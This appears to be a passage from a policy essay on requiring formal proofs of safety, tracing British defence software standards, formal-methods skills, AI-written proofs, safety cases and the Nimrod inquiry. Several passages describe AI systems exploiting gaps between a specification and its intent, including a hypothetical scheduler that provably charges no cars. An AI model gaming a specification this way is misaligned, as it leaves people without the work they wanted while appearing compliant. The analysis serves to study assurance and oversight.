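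Dalrymple and colleagues also count some weaker results as guarantees. One is an estimate of an upper limit on the probability of harm, which becomes reliable as the computer spends more and more time on it. Such an estimate may be very useful, but a supplier has to stop the computer at some point, and the estimate might still be too low. Calling it a proof in a certificate would repeat the mistake in VIPER's brochures.

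### A power grid and a general assistant

The replies work well for the charging district. Its certificate allowed an overload on at most one evening in 10,000, provided that no more than 28 cars charged at once and that each drew 7 kilowatts. If drivers switch to cars that draw 11 kilowatts, 28 cars charging at once would draw 308 kilowatts. The load could then exceed the transformer's 500-kilowatt limit whenever the district's other demand passed 192 kilowatts, which might happen on most evenings.

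A conservative model would allow for 11 kilowatts from every car and lower the cap to 18 cars, which draw at most 198 kilowatts. The original guarantee would then hold for both kinds of car, but if every car still draws 7 kilowatts, up to ten drivers would wait unnecessarily. A meter on the transformer can serve as the monitor, and the backup can switch off the chargers, because a parked car can wait to charge.

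An unlisted hazard could still cause trouble. Suppose a faulty update makes such backups in many districts switch off 100,000 chargers in the same second. At 7 kilowatts each, 700 megawatts of demand would disappear, which could disturb the national grid even though no transformer was overloaded and every district's certificate remained valid. But grid engineers understand such effects and have records of past disturbances, so they can add this one to the specification. The critics are right that nobody would have proved that the power will stay on, but the guarantee would still be worth having because people who know the system could estimate and reduce the risks it leaves out.

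The same replies work much less well for a general assistant. Suppose someone asks one how a town's water pumps restart after a power cut. The person may be an engineer or may be planning an attack, and the harm depends on what they do with the answer. A conservative model has to allow for every possible use, so the only assistant that could be certified under it would refuse almost every useful question. A monitor cannot observe what the person later does with the answer, and a backup controller cannot retract it once they have read it.

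Writing a specification would be no easier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the rule that an AI system should never take an action that might plausibly harm a human. They cite theoretical definitions of harm and causation but admit that neither concept is easy to formalise in general. They note that current AI systems already exploit differences between what people specified and what they meant. Unlike an alarm, an AI system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may well find gaps in its specification. More capable systems could therefore be more likely to cause a harm that the specification omits, even if their proofs are just as good.

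A developer could still prove limits on the assistant's use of its tools, for instance that it cannot read files outside one folder or spend more than £50 without a person's approval. Those limits would not help with the question about the pumps.

Critics complain that proponents cite very capable general AI to show why guarantees matter, but closed systems to show that guarantees are feasible. Proponents reasonably answer that many narrow systems could together do much useful work, and that proved software in power stations and laboratories would make it harder for any AI to cause a catastrophe by hacking them. The disagreement is about how much of the danger passes through systems that engineers can specify, such as a power station's computers, rather than through people, such as operators who might be persuaded to ignore a warning.

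## Whether suppliers and regulators can acquire the skills

Even for a system as manageable as the charging district, a legal duty to prove safety would create several jobs. Someone has to write the specification, someone has to construct the proof, and others have to build and maintain the languages and provers that both depend on. A regulator who did none of this work then has to judge whether to believe the result. A week's course can teach an engineer a lot about reading a specification but very little about writing one, so it matters which skills a law would require, and from whom.

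### Reading a specification and writing one

Praxis trained its own engineers. Jones and Thomas describe a five-day course, with one day on discrete mathematics (sets, logic and the like) and four on VDM or Z. That was enough for computer science graduates to read a formal specification and start to understand it. They learned to write good Z only later, during a project, with experienced colleagues to ask. Thomas co-founded Praxis and had an interest in making formal methods look easy to learn, so his statement that writing Z well took longer is more believable.

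Modelling was probably a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. In *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) studied 12 projects on behalf of Canada's nuclear regulator and two US government bodies. They thought a talented high school student could understand the mathematics, and found that many engineers adapted to well-presented notations. The expression `wind > limit` is easy to learn to read, but someone who knows about helicopters has to decide whether `wind` should mean the strongest gust in the last few seconds or an average over ten minutes. Jones and Thomas similarly say that short courses teach a notation but not how to use it to leave out irrelevant detail.

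People who could do this were scarce. IBM had 40 to 50 skilled people at its laboratory in Hursley, Hampshire, and about as many in its Federal Systems Division in the United States. Most of the other projects had fewer than ten, so the 12 projects together probably had no more than about 200. Those 12 were chosen to represent some 60 serious industrial projects worldwide. The survey acknowledges vested interests in formal methods, but these are unlikely to have made it understate how many people were using them.

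A supplier also needs more than one person who understands the specification. At Hewlett-Packard, a group of specialists worked with a developer to specify a database for monitoring hospital patients. Nobody else in the medical instruments group was willing or able to review the specification. The group already achieved high quality by other means and cared most about getting products to market quickly, so it did not adopt the specification notation.

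### How IBM lost its expertise in Z

IBM's work at Hursley is one of the best-known successes of formal methods, and it also shows how easily a company can lose them. From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM worked with Oxford University to write specifications in the formal notation Z for parts of CICS, a transaction system used by banks and retailers that had well over half a million lines of code. According to Craigen and colleagues, the developers claimed a 9% reduction in the total cost of developing one release. Customers reported 60% fewer errors that needed repair in the field, though most of them had not yet installed the releases that used Z. IBM and the Oxford group shared a Queen's Award for the work in 1992.

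When four participants met in September 2011, they found little sign that Z was still used at Hursley. Jones and Thomas attribute this mainly to there being not quite enough supporters inside the company, some of them moving to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers taking over the choice of methods. One fairly senior manager, told that Z was "just mathematical notation", replied that he hated mathematics.

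Training may have contributed to the problem. IBM's laboratory in Böblingen, Germany, had sent programmers in project groups to an earlier course on VDM. After two weeks of lectures and exercises, each group spent a week starting a formal description of a simplified version of its own product. Hursley had let individuals sign up more or less at random, so it had no group of engineers who all knew the method when the CICS work began.

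Even a large training programme could depend on a few people. Standard Telephones and Cables, a British telecommunications company, trained more than 200 engineers in VDM and discrete mathematics over two or three years. When its management changed, two of the three people who had taken over the teaching left for Praxis. The move helped Praxis but did not change the number of people in Britain who could teach the subject.

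### Why the market stayed small

If formal methods worked as well as the CICS figures suggest, one would expect suppliers to have adopted them without a mandate. In *Inhibiting Factors, Market Structure and the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods*, Cleland and MacKenzie (1994) blamed the limited uptake on deep structural problems in the market. They described the market as led by technology rather than applications, with people looking for uses for a notation or tool instead of starting from a customer's problem. The organisational demands of using the methods successfully also restricted the market.

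Praxis's experience fits this description. The US National Security Agency asked it to build Tokeneer, an experimental system for controlling access to a secure area, to show that formal methods were practical. The agency found no faults in the software and said Praxis's team was the most productive it had ever seen. Praxis even trained two of the agency's interns to extend the system. But the project led to no sales of the SPARK tools and no further work from the agency.

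Selling a formally developed system could also be risky for a small firm. Before it had won the contract for CDIS, an information system for air traffic controllers, Praxis wrote a formal specification to find out what the customer wanted and sent more than 100 requests for clarification. The project cost more than the firm's annual turnover, and Praxis agreed to repair any major faults free of charge for five years. A customer who asked several firms to bid on these terms might well have received only one bid.

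Customers had their own reasons to hesitate. Before National Air Traffic Services (NATS), which manages air traffic in Britain, commissioned iFACTS, Thomas attended a meeting where someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator SPARK code and formal proofs, the regulator might always demand such strong evidence in future. NATS, which is regulated by the Civil Aviation Authority, went ahead anyway. But a company can have reason not to offer proofs even if it trusts them, because unusually good evidence may raise the standard for all its later projects.

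The shortage of training outlasted the mandate. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports an informal survey, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, of 31 people at nine American organisations, including the aviation regulator, Boeing and NASA. Respondents named education among the top three barriers, along with tools and practical matters such as contracts and schedules. The survey was too small and informal to measure how common each barrier was, but the complaints are much the same as those from 20 years earlier.

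### Whether a mandate creates its own supply

Supporters of a mandate can answer that a shortage of skills is a reason to have one. Firms do not train people in proof because customers do not ask for it, and customers do not ask because so few firms can supply it. A mandate would guarantee demand, which would make training and better tools worth paying for. It would also remove the worry at NATS that volunteering evidence would raise the standard, since every company would already have to provide it. Cleland and MacKenzie hoped for a "virtuous circle" of this kind, though they proposed to start it with a national programme.

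Some American evidence supports the argument. Craigen and colleagues say that industrial use of formal methods in the United States began when the government required suppliers to certify the security of certain systems. But they add that restrictions prevented many of the resulting tools from spreading to other users.

Two projects in the survey allow a rough comparison. The Multinet Gateway, a secure link between computer networks, used formal methods because the contract required them. It is unclear whether Loral, the company involved, continued with formal methods projects afterwards, and it decided for unrelated reasons not to seek a high security rating for the gateway. SACEM, a signalling system for a busy Paris railway line, used formal methods largely because its developers were interested in them. They later applied their techniques to two other railway systems and planned to sell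 a set of tools. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a contract can produce one compliant system without leaving behind a lasting group of skilled people.

In Britain, the main skills and tools that suppliers used to meet Def Stan 00-55 existed before the standard. SPARK grew out of research at the government's Malvern establishment and Southampton University. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings defined the language informally in 1987, and Carré's company developed it. He later sold the company to Praxis, and its staff moved there. Praxis was also well established, with about 120 employees in the late 1980s. When Craigen and colleagues visited in May 1992, it had carried out more than a dozen significant projects with formal methods in three years, and the standard had been in force for only the last of those years.

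The mandate did create work for people with these skills. The Ministry made the standard compulsory for SHOLIS, which gave Praxis experience of proof on a real system and produced a public record of the effort it took. The 1997 issue of the standard included several examples from the project, so other suppliers could learn from it.

Jones and Thomas say that Praxis's use of formal methods to specify whole systems was "unusual if not unique". Most other groups specified only small, critical components. Jones and Thomas do not count the firms that could have complied with the standard. They describe no firm that acquired the full range of skills because the standard required it, but this is weak evidence that none did, because they wrote mainly about projects they knew at first hand and could have missed one.

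Time alone does not explain the lack of new suppliers. Craigen and colleagues loosely generalise that organisations spend about three years exploring formal methods, three experimenting with them and three absorbing them into normal work. A firm that started in April 1991 would have finished in 2000, more than four years before the mandate ended. But throughout those nine years it would have needed confidence that the Ministry would keep the rule and place enough orders to pay for the training. A firm that expected the Ministry to relent could save money by waiting. The record therefore offers some evidence that a mandate can keep existing specialists in business, but very little that it creates many new ones.

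Advanced AI developers would start from a better position. They have far more money than Praxis had, and Jones and Thomas think that computer science graduates now have a much better grounding in the theory. Facebook bought a company of verification specialists in 2013 and built tools that its engineers use routinely, and Amazon set up a similar group for its cloud services. These firms acquired expertise without a mandate on the scale of the Ministry's. But much of this work uses tools that check finished code for errors, which companies accept more readily than asking every developer to write formal specifications. Such work alone would not produce enough people who can specify what an AI system must never do.

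### What AI changes for the prover

Tools can make some skills unnecessary. In the early 1990s the British chip maker INMOS built a checker for part of a new processor and limited it to a class of problems that a computer can always settle. Engineers could run it on their designs without following the logic in detail. AI may now remove the need for such skills in a much wider range of proofs.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used 12,504 formal specifications to test "vericoding", in which an AI model is given a formal specification and writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. Existing language models, with no special training for the task, succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose automatic prover finds much of the proof. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where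 the model usually has to supply more of the proof itself. The paper also reports that on the easier task of verification alone in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark is a co-author, and his plan for provably safe systems depends on progress of this kind.

The problems differed across the three languages, so the percentages are not directly comparable. *AlgoVeri*, a later benchmark, uses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. Gemini 3 Flash solved 31 of them (40.3%) in Dafny, about half the rate on the earlier benchmark. This suggests that success depends heavily on the choice of problems. Newer models will probably do better, as they already have on a far larger program in the work on Signal's encryption.

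A 40% success rate is less alarming for proofs than for answers nobody can check, because a computer can tell which proofs are valid. If a model had an independent 40% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would produce at least one valid proof 92% of the time, and the supplier could discard the failures. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may fail at a hard problem every time. But those failures waste computing time rather than produce an unsafe program that looks safe.

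This works because checking a proof is a mechanical task. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom, a stated assumption or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. One such rule says that `A` and `A ⇒ B` together give `B`. Take this short proof, in which the first two lines are assumptions:

1. `wind > limit`
2. `wind > limit ⇒ alarm`
3. `alarm`

The checker verifies line 3 by comparing symbols. The left side of line 2 matches line 1 and its right side matches line 3, so the rule applies. The check does not depend on what wind is, or on who wrote the proof and why. If line 2 read `wind ≥ limit ⇒ alarm`, its left side would no longer match line 1, and the checker would reject the proof. The conclusion would still be true, but the prover would have to add the missing step from `>` to `≥`. A longer proof needs more of these comparisons, but they are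 no harder.

A regulator could therefore accept proofs from an untrusted AI, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, once someone has examined the small proof checker. Two teams could also write checkers independently and run both. People would still have to choose the axioms and assumptions themselves, because a prover that can add a false assumption can prove anything. They would also have to judge whether the proved statement was the one worth proving.

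### Why people still have to read the specification

In the vericoding benchmark, researchers give the model a finished specification. The results are therefore evidence of how well AI can write programs and proofs, but not of whether it can work out what people want.

Suppose the charging company asks an AI system for a scheduling program that provably meets this specification:

`charging ≤ 28`

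The AI could return a program that never charges any cars. The proof would be valid and very short, and every driver would wake up to a car with no more charge than the night before. The company might then add a requirement to charge as many cars as the limit allows:

`charging = min(28, waiting)`

This rules out the idle program. But if 40 cars are waiting every evening, a program could still leave out the same 12 each time. To prevent that, someone has to decide what would be fair, such as whether a nurse on call should go ahead of a neighbour who plugged in first. An AI system could suggest rules and find the loopholes in each, which would save the company a lot of time. The choice still belongs to the people who live with the schedule, and somebody has to confirm that the final formula matches their choice.

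Experts can get even short statements wrong. Jones and Thomas mention many stories of machine-checked proofs that did not establish what the user intended. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, had the same difficulty when it assembled 68 mathematical problems for AI to solve in Lean. Others had already formalised 50 of them, and Epoch used AI to formalise the remaining 18. Its staff reviewed those 18 statements but warned that they were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. These were fairly simple statements in mathematics, where every term has an exact definition. A specification for an AI agent would probably be longer and include many terms that have no exact definition.

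OpenAI's recent mathematical results illustrate what machine checking adds and what people must still do. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It retracted three of them for errors less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts.

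A proof checker rejects a step with a wrong sign, so the obvious remedy for such errors is to formalise every proof. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, and worried mainly about proofs that had no Lean version.

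Formalising a proof has at least become much faster. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. The seL4 team needed years for its proof, although verifying a kernel is a very different task.

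The Navier–Stokes proof also had a problem that the checker could not detect. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. A similar mismatch in a safety certificate could matter much more. If officials approved a system after reading an English summary, but the machine had checked a proof of something else, they would be relying on an unproved claim.

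AI therefore reduces the need for people who can write proofs, a scarce skill, but increases the need for people who can check specifications, which is also scarce. Once proofs are easy to produce, suppliers can produce far more of them, and someone has to read the specification that comes with each one. Fewer people would get to know a specification by trying to prove things about it, which is how the SHOLIS engineers caught errors that the formal reviews had missed. Suppliers would need another way to catch such errors, such as asking a second team to predict how the system should behave in difficult cases and comparing its answers with the specification.

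### Who would judge the proofs

The customer for SHOLIS inspected none of its proofs, so the defence record provides little evidence of how well officials can judge them. Civilian regulators have more experience, which gives fairly encouraging evidence that officials can read specifications but is less encouraging about the cost of a full assessment.

An American committee of industry and government representatives had to review the rules of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The rules had been described in English and a rough programming notation, so researchers at the University of California, Irvine, rewrote them in a formal notation based on diagrams, which they had worked hard to make readable. Craigen and colleagues found that the committee much preferred the new version, and that its members now argued about what the system should do instead of about grammar.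 Praxis similarly used each formal specification to write a clearer one in English for its clients.

The Darlington nuclear power station in Canada was a harder case. The developers had already written its emergency shutdown software when the regulator and its investigator, the software engineer David Parnas, recommended formal methods. Up to 30 people at a time worked on the verification, which cost about $4 million and may have delayed the station's licence by two or three months. Each month of delay cost the operator $20 million in interest. The regulator was satisfied, but some of the operator's managers became less keen to replace hardware controls with software. The expense came partly from immature methods and a lack of tools, and partly from starting after the code was finished, which also happened at the Sizewell B reactor in Britain.

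If a supplier submits an AI-written proof that a machine can check, running the checker takes little skill. The regulator's staff would mainly need to read the specification and question its assumptions, and Praxis's course suggests that a graduate could start learning to read one within a week. The staff would not have to work through the proof themselves, unlike someone checking the Z proofs for SHOLIS. A law could make this easier by requiring suppliers to submit only proofs that a published checker can verify and to keep the specification short enough to read.

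OpenAI's unpublished work shows why that first condition matters. The company says its model has also settled part of another famous problem, in a proof of 1,147 pages. It has given the proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. A regulator that accepted proofs written for human readers could have to do the same kind of checking for every application.

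The volume of material to review is a problem even with good tools. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of the 30 had a formal proof in Lean. Another mathematician found even the 40 or so pages of summaries overwhelming. An AI company could submit thousands of valid proofs about minor properties of its system, and officials would have to notice that none of them covered the dangerous properties.

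Assessors need broader expertise to notice what a proof leaves out than to read it. Craigen and colleagues say that regulators need to know which techniques a supplier has used and what their limits are. For the charging district, an assessor would also need to know that new cars might draw more power than the proof assumes. For an AI agent, the assessor would need to understand the software that confines it, how an attacker might get around that software, and how people will use the agent. One person is unlikely to know all this, so a regulator would need a team.

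The survey distinguishes regulators that certify the product from those that certify the supplier's process for making it, and notes that Def Stan 00-55 proposed to certify professionals. If regulators approved people, officials would not have to examine every proof, much as a building inspector can rely on a qualified engineer's calculations. This would work only if someone independent could judge competence, and if approved specialists had enough standing to refuse to sign off their employer's work.

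Official bodies would also have to compete for these specialists. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians are leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups that combine AI with mathematics. If these few companies hired most of the people who could judge a proof, a regulator would have to rely on experts who had recently worked for a supplier or hoped to work for one. Assessors also lack settled procedures for simpler tasks. Gekker and colleagues rank developing protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among their priorities, two places above formal verification.

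## From a required method to a required argument in defence

The Ministry of Defence replaced Def Stan 00-55 with Issue 3 of Def Stan 00-56 in December 2004. Suppliers no longer had to prove their software correct, but they had to convince the Ministry that the whole system was safe. A regulator without enough people to judge proofs might prefer such a rule, but writing and judging a convincing safety argument also turned out to need scarce skills.

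### One requirement written two ways

A prescriptive rule names the method a supplier must use, while a goal-based rule states the outcome the supplier must show and lets it choose and justify the means. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires that people be prevented from falling over. A landowner could meet the goal-based rule by building a wall or moving the path inland.

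For the ship's wind alarm, a prescriptive rule like the one in Def Stan 00-55 might read:

*The supplier shall specify the alarm software in a formal notation and prove that the code meets the specification.*

A goal-based rule for the same software might read:

*The supplier shall show that the risk to helicopters from a missing or false wind warning is acceptably low.*

An inspector can enforce the prescriptive rule by asking for the specification and the proof, but a supplier can comply even if salt has made the sensor read 3 knots low. Under the goal-based rule, the supplier has to deal with the sensor, because a missing warning is dangerous whatever causes it. This rule is harder to enforce, because the inspector has to decide what "acceptably low" means and whether the supplier's evidence is enough. One supplier might offer a proof and calibration records for the sensor, while another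 might offer two separately written programs and a second instrument that the crew can read by eye.

Real standards usually mix prescriptive and goal-based requirements. The 1997 issue of Def Stan 00-55 required a safety case as well as proof, and Penny and colleagues counted parts of both defence standards as goal-based while the mandate was still in force. Despite its reputation for being prescriptive, DO-178C, the current civil standard for aircraft software, lets developers use other methods if the certifier agrees, as Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on whether such standards work.

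### What Def Stan 00-56 required from 2004

The mandatory part of the 2004 issue is 22 pages long. Under the 2007 text, issued to clarify the requirements, a "system" includes people and procedures as well as software. The contractor has to identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting accidents would be, and reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk reaches that level when the cost of reducing it further, which can include lost military capability, would grossly outweigh the benefit. Contractors should remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise prefer engineered protection to relying on people.

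The contractor then presents the safety case. The evidence must be compelling, objective where possible, and in proportion to the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. It must also be diverse, so that a mistake in one item does not undermine the whole argument. For the wind alarm, a proof and a sea trial would be diverse, because the trial might reveal a compiler error that could make the proof irrelevant, and the proof covers a wind exactly equal to the limit, which the trial might never include.

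Menon and colleagues at the University of York, who wrote guidance on the standard, divide the argument about software into four parts. The table applies them to the alarm.

| Part of the argument | What the supplier has to show | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A warning above 35 knots is the right requirement for a safe landing | Hazard analysis and flight trials in winds from several directions |
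| Satisfaction | The software gives the warning when it should | Proof and tests |
| Traceability | Each safety requirement comes from a hazard and leads to a part of the code | A reviewed chain of documents |
| Quality | The program is free of basic errors such as overflow, and the evidence is about the version in use | Static analysis or proof, and version records |

Proof can provide most of the evidence for satisfaction and some for quality. It provides little evidence for validity, the part of the argument that would have to address the turbulence over the flight deck. On validity, the new standard covered more of what mattered than the old one, at least on paper.

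The mandatory part does not name any technique for checking software. The demand for objective evidence gave suppliers a reason to offer a proof, but a supplier with other good evidence could leave it out. Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Civil Aviation Authority, describe draft rules for air traffic software that show where analysis remains hard to replace. They say that testing cannot convincingly show that software fails less often than about once in 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years of continuous running, so a supplier that claims greater reliability needs other evidence. The draft rules therefore required a second, independent argument for the most critical functions, and proof would be a natural choice for one of the two.

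### The reasons for the change

Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, says the advantage of the new approach is greater flexibility, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components. Such components were difficult under a proof mandate because a supplier that buys an operating system may not have its source code, let alone a formal specification of it. SHOLIS had avoided the problem because it had no operating system, but few modern ships could run on software built that way. Hamilton also expected difficulties with the new approach, because suppliers and buyers would need new skills in developing and justifying safety claims.

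The Ministry had also been reviewing its standards more widely. McDermid's *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* attributes the proposals for change to industry's experience of using the standards and to a Ministry process called "Standards Breakthrough". *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) places the safety case in a wider European trend, in which regulators had begun to expect developers and operators to argue for the safety of their own systems, when previously the norm had been to comply with a code. McDermid and Kelly were not detached observers, since both worked at York, which later helped the Ministry to apply the new approach.

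Penny and colleagues make the fullest general case against prescriptive rules, though they write about civil aviation. They credit much of the British interest in goal-based rules to two official reports, the Robens report on safety at work and Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. If a company follows every prescribed step and an accident still happens, the rules seem to be at fault, so people come to see safety as the regulator's job. Prescriptive rules also reflect best practice when officials wrote them, so they can eventually prevent companies from adopting something better. They can also exclude equally safe foreign products built to another standard.

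The argument that rules become outdated is strongest when a rule names a specific technique. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which might have prevented errors in assembly language but cannot apply to most modern languages. The argument is weaker against a requirement for proof in general, since tools can improve without making the requirement obsolete. For example, Def Stan 00-55 became easier to meet when the Simplifier's computing time fell from days to minutes.

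None of these accounts gives the failure of formal methods as a reason for the change. Suppliers' objections to the cost of proof may well have been part of the "industrial experience" that McDermid mentions, and the shortage of skilled people may have mattered too, but both are inferences. The documented reasons concern how to write rules for varied systems with bought-in parts, and they would apply almost as well to a mandate for a particular testing method. An opponent of provable AI safety therefore cannot cite the 2004 decision as an official finding that proof did not work.

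### Why guidance was hard to write

Penny and colleagues report that, even before 2004, some contractors had struggled to formulate reasonable safety arguments or provide convincing evidence. Safety specialists were scarce, and a contractor that hired one from outside might get someone who did not know the product. Often the specialist joined after the design was finished and had to justify whatever the designers had chosen. By then some of the evidence might be impossible to collect, for example if nobody had recorded how many hours the software had run between faults. Penny and colleagues expected the change of culture to take several years.

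Jolliffe says that people expected Def Stan 00-56 to provide guidance on software, but that this "proved elusive" despite several attempts to supply it. The lack of guidance affected equipment such as the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team, according to Menon and colleagues, had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software were safe. The Ministry had ordered those helicopters in the 1990s, so the 2004 change did not create the problem, but it also gave officials no clear way to resolve it.

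The Ministry paid York and its partners to write a standard of best practice, and they finished the first version in August 2009. Its central idea is the "assurance deficit", a gap in knowledge that reduces confidence in a safety claim. For the wind alarm, one deficit might be that nobody has checked the compiler. Menon and colleagues sort deficits into three classes. If a deficit could hardly affect the safety argument, the supplier may leave it. If a deficit's possible effect is too serious to justify under any circumstances, the supplier must reduce it or stop. For deficits in between, the supplier must pay for more evidence unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

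An unchecked compiler might be tolerable on a ship where the crew also read the wind from a separate dial, but unacceptable on one where a computer decided by itself whether a helicopter could land. Menon and colleagues therefore say that no standard pattern of argument can be declared sufficient for a particular claim. They also deliberately gave no guidance on how to develop software, because that would have conflicted with the goal-based approach. Their guidance would help a supplier think carefully about whether its alarm needed a proof, but it would not answer the question, because doing so would have brought back a prescriptive rule.

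This helps to explain why suppliers kept downloading the obsolete Def Stan 00-55. They may just have wanted instructions to follow, so the downloads are not evidence that they had come to like proof.

The 2014 reissue of 00-55 was a compromise. Parsons (2014), in *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3*, announcing a seminar on it, said the Ministry was "resurrecting" the standard in response to continuing difficulties with military software and complex electronics. Jolliffe adds that the Ministry needed clarity and consistency when it bought such software. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the Ministry's procurement arm, lists five objectives:

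- define safety requirements that deal with the software's contribution to hazards;
- preserve those requirements as designers break them into smaller ones;
- demonstrate that the product satisfies them;
- identify and mitigate failures that emerge from unintended behaviour;
- establish as much confidence in all this as the software's contribution to the risk warrants.

These are still goals. For the method, contractors could turn to open standards such as DO-178, IEC 61508 and, for aircraft electronics, DO-254. The Ministry kept control of the outcome and took the detailed methods from civil industry. But the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) noted in 2015 that DO-178 and DO-254 did not explicitly cover security, although an attack on a connected aircraft could make it unsafe. The new 00-55 therefore had a separate security requirement.

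Def Stan 00-56 has also become more definite. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. It also added a general matrix to its guidance for buyers and contractors to use when agreeing which clauses apply. The matrix takes up 24 pages, two more than the whole mandatory part of the standard in 2004. The flexible approach still needed detailed rules, and the parties now had to settle more of the detail in each contract.

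### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, that escaping fuel had probably caught fire on a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. He found that if they had prepared it with proper care, they would have discovered the danger and prevented the accident.

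BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave the Ministry the impression that it had finished the task. The Ministry's project team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to act as a check on either of them. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case already believed its conclusion, so they treated the analysis as paperwork.

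A good flying record, like the test mileage of an autonomous car, is a poor guide to safety once conditions change. The RAF fitted the Nimrod fleet for mid-air refuelling only in 1982, after more than a decade of service. An author who wants to confirm that an aircraft is safe, rather than find out whether it is, will cite its 30 years of flying without asking what has changed in that time.

Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case", so that its title would no longer imply that the system was safe. He wanted it to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and he wanted the people who knew and operated the system to write more of it instead of routinely paying outsiders to do so. He also called for an independent regulator for military aviation, and the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

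Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had already described safety cases in *Safety Case Development* as becoming larger, more complex and more expensive. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, this growth also made them harder to understand and update, and many safety engineers had no systematic way to work out how a change affected the argument. The University of York's remedy was Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that links each claim to the claims and evidence supporting it. York's paper *The Goal Structuring Notation* says that earlier safety cases had relied almost entirely on prose, which was often unclear and badly organised.

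Haddon-Cave warned that such diagrams could lead authors into the same trap if they put "the platform is safe" at the top and then looked for evidence to place underneath. A diagram makes a missing link easier to see only if the reader is looking for one.

The Nimrod case is evidence of what can happen to safety cases under the Ministry's own management. A supplier, a customer and an independent adviser all took part in the process, and none of them stopped a bad argument. The case is poor evidence about the decision to drop the proof mandate, because BAE Systems did most of its work before the 2004 issue came out, and the fire involved fuel and a hot duct, so no proof about software would have prevented it.

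### Leveson's objection and a reply

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She proposed that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases were effective.

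A system's survival of attempts to break it can be better evidence of safety than favourable test results its supplier went looking for. Suppose 90% of systems submitted to a regulator are safe, and a supplier looking for favourable results could find some for 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Such results should raise the regulator's confidence that a system is safe only from 90% to about 90.5%. Now suppose a hostile team tries to break each system, and 95% of safe systems survive but only 30% of unsafe ones do. Surviving should raise confidence from 90% to about 97%, and failing should reduce it to about 39%. The figures are invented, but they show that evidence is weak if a supplier could have produced it almost as easily for a dangerous system.

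The York researchers had answered part of this objection before Leveson wrote. Menon and colleagues point out that Def Stan 00-56 recommended challenging the safety case throughout the system's life and trying to refute it. In their own guidance, they advise managers to accept an argument only if the supplier presents evidence of a search for counter-evidence. Both were only advice, but the mandatory part of the 2007 text required contractors to analyse data from the system in use and investigate anything that might contradict the safety case. Menon and colleagues add that uncertainty about software exists under any approach, and that a written argument at least makes it explicit.

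This is a good defence of the standard, but Leveson's objection is also about how people behave under it. The supplier who wants the contract also searches for the counter-evidence. The 2007 text let the Ministry decide whether to appoint an independent safety auditor, and allowed the auditor to be the contractor's own employee. An adviser from another company had not been enough for the Nimrod. The defence would be more convincing if the standard had required a hostile review by people whom the supplier neither employed nor chose.

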